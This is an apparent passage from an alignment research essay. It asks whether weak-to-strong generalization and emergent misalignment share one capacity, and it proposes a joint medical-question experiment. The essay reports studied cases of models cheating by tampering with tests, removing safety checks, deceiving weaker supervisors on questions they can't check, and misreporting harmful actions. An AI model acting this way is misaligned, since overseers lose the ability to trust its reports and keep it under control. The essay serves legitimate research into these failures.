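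This difference limits premise 4 without breaking it. One ability could still produce both results, at different error rates.

### Ignorance or harm

A weak supervisor makes errors out of ignorance, whereas the bad answers that cause emergent misalignment usually come from a model that researchers asked to write them. The nearest evidence on natural errors is in an appendix, where Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed human work, including poor maths solutions and real code with security holes. Once they excluded models that had become incoherent, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset. The toxic persona feature was not very active in these models, although it was strongly active in models trained on synthetic bad advice.

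We would expect this if honest mistakes don't suggest a bad character. But incoherence could appear after only 5 to 10 training steps, so the coherent models may have learned little from the flawed answers. Wang and colleagues don't rule out that human data can cause real emergent misalignment. Errors also don't have to be harmful to cause broad misalignment, since Villegas-Suarez and colleagues produced it with false answers about trivia and sports.

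If apparent intent is what matters, the simplest version of the argument fails because of this difference. The same ability could still underlie both capacities, but using it well on weak labels would not itself lead the student to misbehave.

### Discarding the errors or learning them

The most serious problem is that a student gets a high PGR by not repeating its supervisor's errors, while the models in emergent misalignment experiments have learned to repeat the errors in their training data. Within a single training run, each outcome makes the other less likely, because a student that ignores a wrong answer hasn't learned the behaviour that would have to spread to other tasks.

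Some results suggest that broad misalignment does depend on learning the errors. When Paulo and colleagues trained a model only on the fifth of the examples that contributed least to broad misalignment, it also gave bad advice on the training subject less often, just under 80% of the time instead of about 95%. The models that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained on false answers repeated the falsehoods when writing freely, but still assigned more probability to the true answer on multiple-choice questions. A successful weak-to-strong student can also identify the right answer, but it gives that answer instead of repeating the errors in its labels.

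On any one dataset, PGR and misalignment could easily be negatively correlated, even if a single ability underlies both. A high PGR therefore can't be taken as direct evidence that the same model will behave badly. The two could still be linked across datasets, because the same ability might lead a model to discard errors when they are rare and adopt them when they are nearly all it sees. To test this, researchers would have to train two copies of the same model on different datasets, measuring the gain on one and misalignment on the other.

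Timing might also connect the two. Students can learn their supervisor's mistakes late in training, and emergent misalignment can also appear late, so a long enough run on weak labels might first produce gains and then misalignment.

### Accuracy or conduct

Weak-to-strong experiments usually measure accuracy, while emergent misalignment experiments measure conduct. This difference is mostly a gap in what researchers have recorded, so it limits the inference from one capacity to the other but doesn't invalidate it. The gap is partly due to output format, because a student model that outputs only a probability can't answer open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

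Training that provides so little information may still shape a model's character. In reinforcement learning experiments by Wang and colleagues, a model received only a score for each answer, yet rewarding wrong answers made it broadly misaligned. They concluded that misalignment must be "easy to specify". However, their model wrote out those wrong answers itself, whereas a student that answers only yes or no never writes a full answer.

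Wang and colleagues also came close to testing the conduct of a weakly supervised model. They compared two copies of a model from the o3-mini family trained on programming tasks. One copy's grader failed to detect tampering with the tests, and that copy ended up cheating about 80% of the time. Both copies scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the cheating copy was more likely to answer confidently when it lacked the tools it needed, and to remove safety checks that got in its way. A standard test of conduct could therefore miss the effects of weak supervision. However, this grader had one exploitable blind spot rather than a range of unintentional errors, and the comparison did not measure how well the model learned the correct answers despite its grader's mistakes.

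### Misbehaving where the supervisor can't check

A student could also satisfy its supervisor on questions the supervisor understands and misbehave on the rest. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, looked for this by training students on a weaker model's labels to judge which of two replies is harmless. They also added a competing goal. In one version, the student got an extra reward for favouring the harmful reply whenever it already leaned that way. In another, it also trained on data about which replies are helpful, a goal that can conflict with harmlessness.

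Yang and colleagues then took the questions that a student got right without the second goal and wrong with it. Their deception score is the share of these questions that the student knows the answer to and the supervisor doesn't. A model counts as knowing an answer if it is at least 75% confident in it after training on correct labels. In the first set of experiments, scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 with the smallest supervisor. Scores rose as the gap between student and supervisor widened, and the researchers conclude that stronger students are probably more prone to deceive.

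"Deception" seems too strong a word, because in the version with the extra reward, the loss almost guarantees the pattern. Let p be the student's probability for the harmless reply and w the supervisor's. While p is below 0.5, the loss is:

L = CE(p, w) + 0.5 · CE(p, 0)

This is smallest at p = w/1.5. If the supervisor is 90% confident, the minimum is at 0.6, so training moves the student to the harmless side, where the extra reward stops. If the supervisor is 60% confident, the minimum is at 0.4, and the student can settle on the harmful side. The change comes at w = 0.75, which is also the confidence below which the supervisor counts as not knowing. The student can behave this way without representing what its supervisor can check, because the second goal outweighs the first wherever the first is weak.

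The rise in the deception score with student capability is also weaker evidence than it seems. Larger students know more, so there are more questions that only they know. Yang and colleagues point out that the deception score grew faster than this set of questions, but that could happen with no change in the tendency to deceive. Suppose the supervisor is unsure about half of all questions, and all the new errors fall at random within that half. If the student's knowledge of that half rises from 20% to 60%, the set grows from 10% to 30% of all questions, while the deception score grows from 0.2 to 0.6.

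The loss calculation doesn't cover every case. Yang and colleagues found similar scores when students learned only which reply the supervisor preferred, not how confident it was, though the students did not reliably beat their supervisors there. They also found a similar pattern with no second goal. They call that result ambiguous, because a larger student knows the answers to more of the questions that its supervisor mislabels, and so has more right answers to lose.

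None of this gives much support to premise 4. The researchers wrote the bad goal into the training, so the student didn't need to infer it from flawed labels, and the misbehaviour consisted of errors on the trained task.

Later work has the same limitation. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, measured the share of a student's errors that it makes confidently on questions where the supervisor is unsure. Across eight combinations of training method and dataset, that share ranged from 0.2% to 46%. It rose with the spread of the student's confidence (rank correlation 0.93). Some of that correlation follows from the definition, since a student whose confidence always stays near 50% can't be confidently wrong. *When Agents Collude* (2026) does test conduct. A weaker model trained for honesty supervises a stronger one, and the researchers check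 whether the stronger model takes harmful actions or misreports them. But that experiment tests whether honesty passes from the weak model to the strong one, not how a student interprets a source that looks malicious.

### What the two results could share

A defender of premise 4 can still point to two things that both results seem to need. One is the ability to recognise errors. A student model that has already learned the right answer can override a wrong label, and the same knowledge lets it recognise dangerous medical advice. This fits the link that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found between disbelief and misalignment.

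The other is a preference for the simplest account of the data. For weak labels, that account is roughly "these are correct answers, with some mistakes". For thousands of pieces of bad advice about cars, it is "this assistant gives bad advice", without the extra condition "but only about cars". If larger models are better both at spotting errors and at finding simple accounts, they should recover more correct answers from weak labels and misbehave more widely after training on the bad car advice.

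I find this plausible as far as it goes, but it makes premise 4 true too cheaply.

Larger models know more, which helps with almost everything, so gains from weak labels and the ability to infer intent could both increase with size even if nothing else connects them. Training also generally produces a preference for simple solutions, which has no particular connection with intent.

The case against a shared capacity is that the gains from weak labels need only concept inference, if they need inference at all. Emergent misalignment involves a change in how the model behaves on unrelated subjects. Recognising what a set of labels is about doesn't produce that change, which requires either character inference or the strengthening of an existing tendency.

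Two other findings fit this view. Paulo and colleagues found that models broadly agree on which examples are harmful, but that the examples with the most influence on misalignment differ across model families and sizes. If models misbehaved because they had weighed the evidence about a source, they should largely agree on which examples are the most revealing. This isn't decisive, because models that know different things could find different examples revealing. Li and colleagues could also use the original model's representations to predict where misalignment would spread, without reference to intent.

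The case against one capacity predicting the other seems stronger. Both results probably involve recognizing errors, which is necessary for inferring intent but not sufficient.

### A joint experiment

Multiple-choice medical questions would suit a joint experiment. Each training example would be a full reply that picks an option and explains it. Researchers could then score the student's accuracy on new medical questions and put unrelated questions to the same student to test its conduct. They would vary four things:

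1. **Student size.** They would use several sizes from one model family. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that the gain depends on pretraining, so they should also compare versions of one model saved at different points in pretraining, which differ in knowledge but not in parameter count.
2. **Error share.** Wrong answers would make up 20%, 50% or 80% of the data.
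3. **Error type.** A small model would make honest errors, and another model would write deliberate ones for the same questions. The two sets should be equally dangerous and equally improbable to the student before training.
4. **Stated purpose.** Before the main training, the student would read documents attributing the answers to a trainee doing their best, to a saboteur, or to no one in particular.

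The documents improve on the benign-purpose control because they vary only the motive. The training examples stay identical, and the student has reason to expect errors from both the trainee and the saboteur. The documents also matter because, when the errors are closely matched, the answers themselves reveal little about the motive.

The table gives the predictions of three accounts. In the first, a single ability to infer intent produces both results. In the second, the student recovers the truth by inferring the concept, and a separate capacity to infer character changes its behavior. In the third, the student infers nothing about the source, and training on bad answers strengthens a general tendency to behave badly.

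| Condition | One shared ability | Two separate abilities | No inference about the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% honest errors | Larger students recover more truth; conduct stays good | Same | Gain varies with the task and length of training; conduct stays good |
| 20% deliberate errors | Conduct slightly worse than with honest errors, most of all in larger students | Conduct may worsen, but not in step with the gain | Conduct worsens only if students learn the errors |
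| 80% honest errors | Accuracy falls; conduct stays fairly good | Student seems ignorant, not malicious | Conduct as bad as with matched deliberate errors |
| 80% deliberate errors | Conduct worst in larger students | Bad conduct, with or without a size trend | Bad conduct; larger students worse only if they learn the errors better |
| Saboteur instead of trainee | Conduct worse, and the difference grows with size | Conduct worse, whatever the student's gain | No difference |
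| Students of similar size | Those that gain most from 20% honest errors behave worst after 80% deliberate ones | No such link | No such link once students are equally good at spotting errors |

The condition in the first row is the closest to existing weak-to-strong experiments, but it barely distinguishes between the accounts. The last two rows distinguish between them best. The 50% condition would help locate the point where students stop discarding errors and start learning them.

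A null result for the saboteur would need careful interpretation, because models often learn from documents with clear warnings as if the warnings weren't there. Researchers should check that the student can at least report who wrote the answers. They should also train some students on the documents alone, in case reading about sabotage is enough to affect their behavior.

The conduct tests need to include prompts that resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues found that such prompts can reveal misalignment even when only 5% of the training mixture is insecure code. Models of different sizes should be compared at equal training loss as well as after equal numbers of examples, so that faster learning isn't mistaken for greater suspicion.

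The comparison among students of similar size would also need many models. With ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Saved versions of a single model are easy to add, but they are too similar to count as independent cases.
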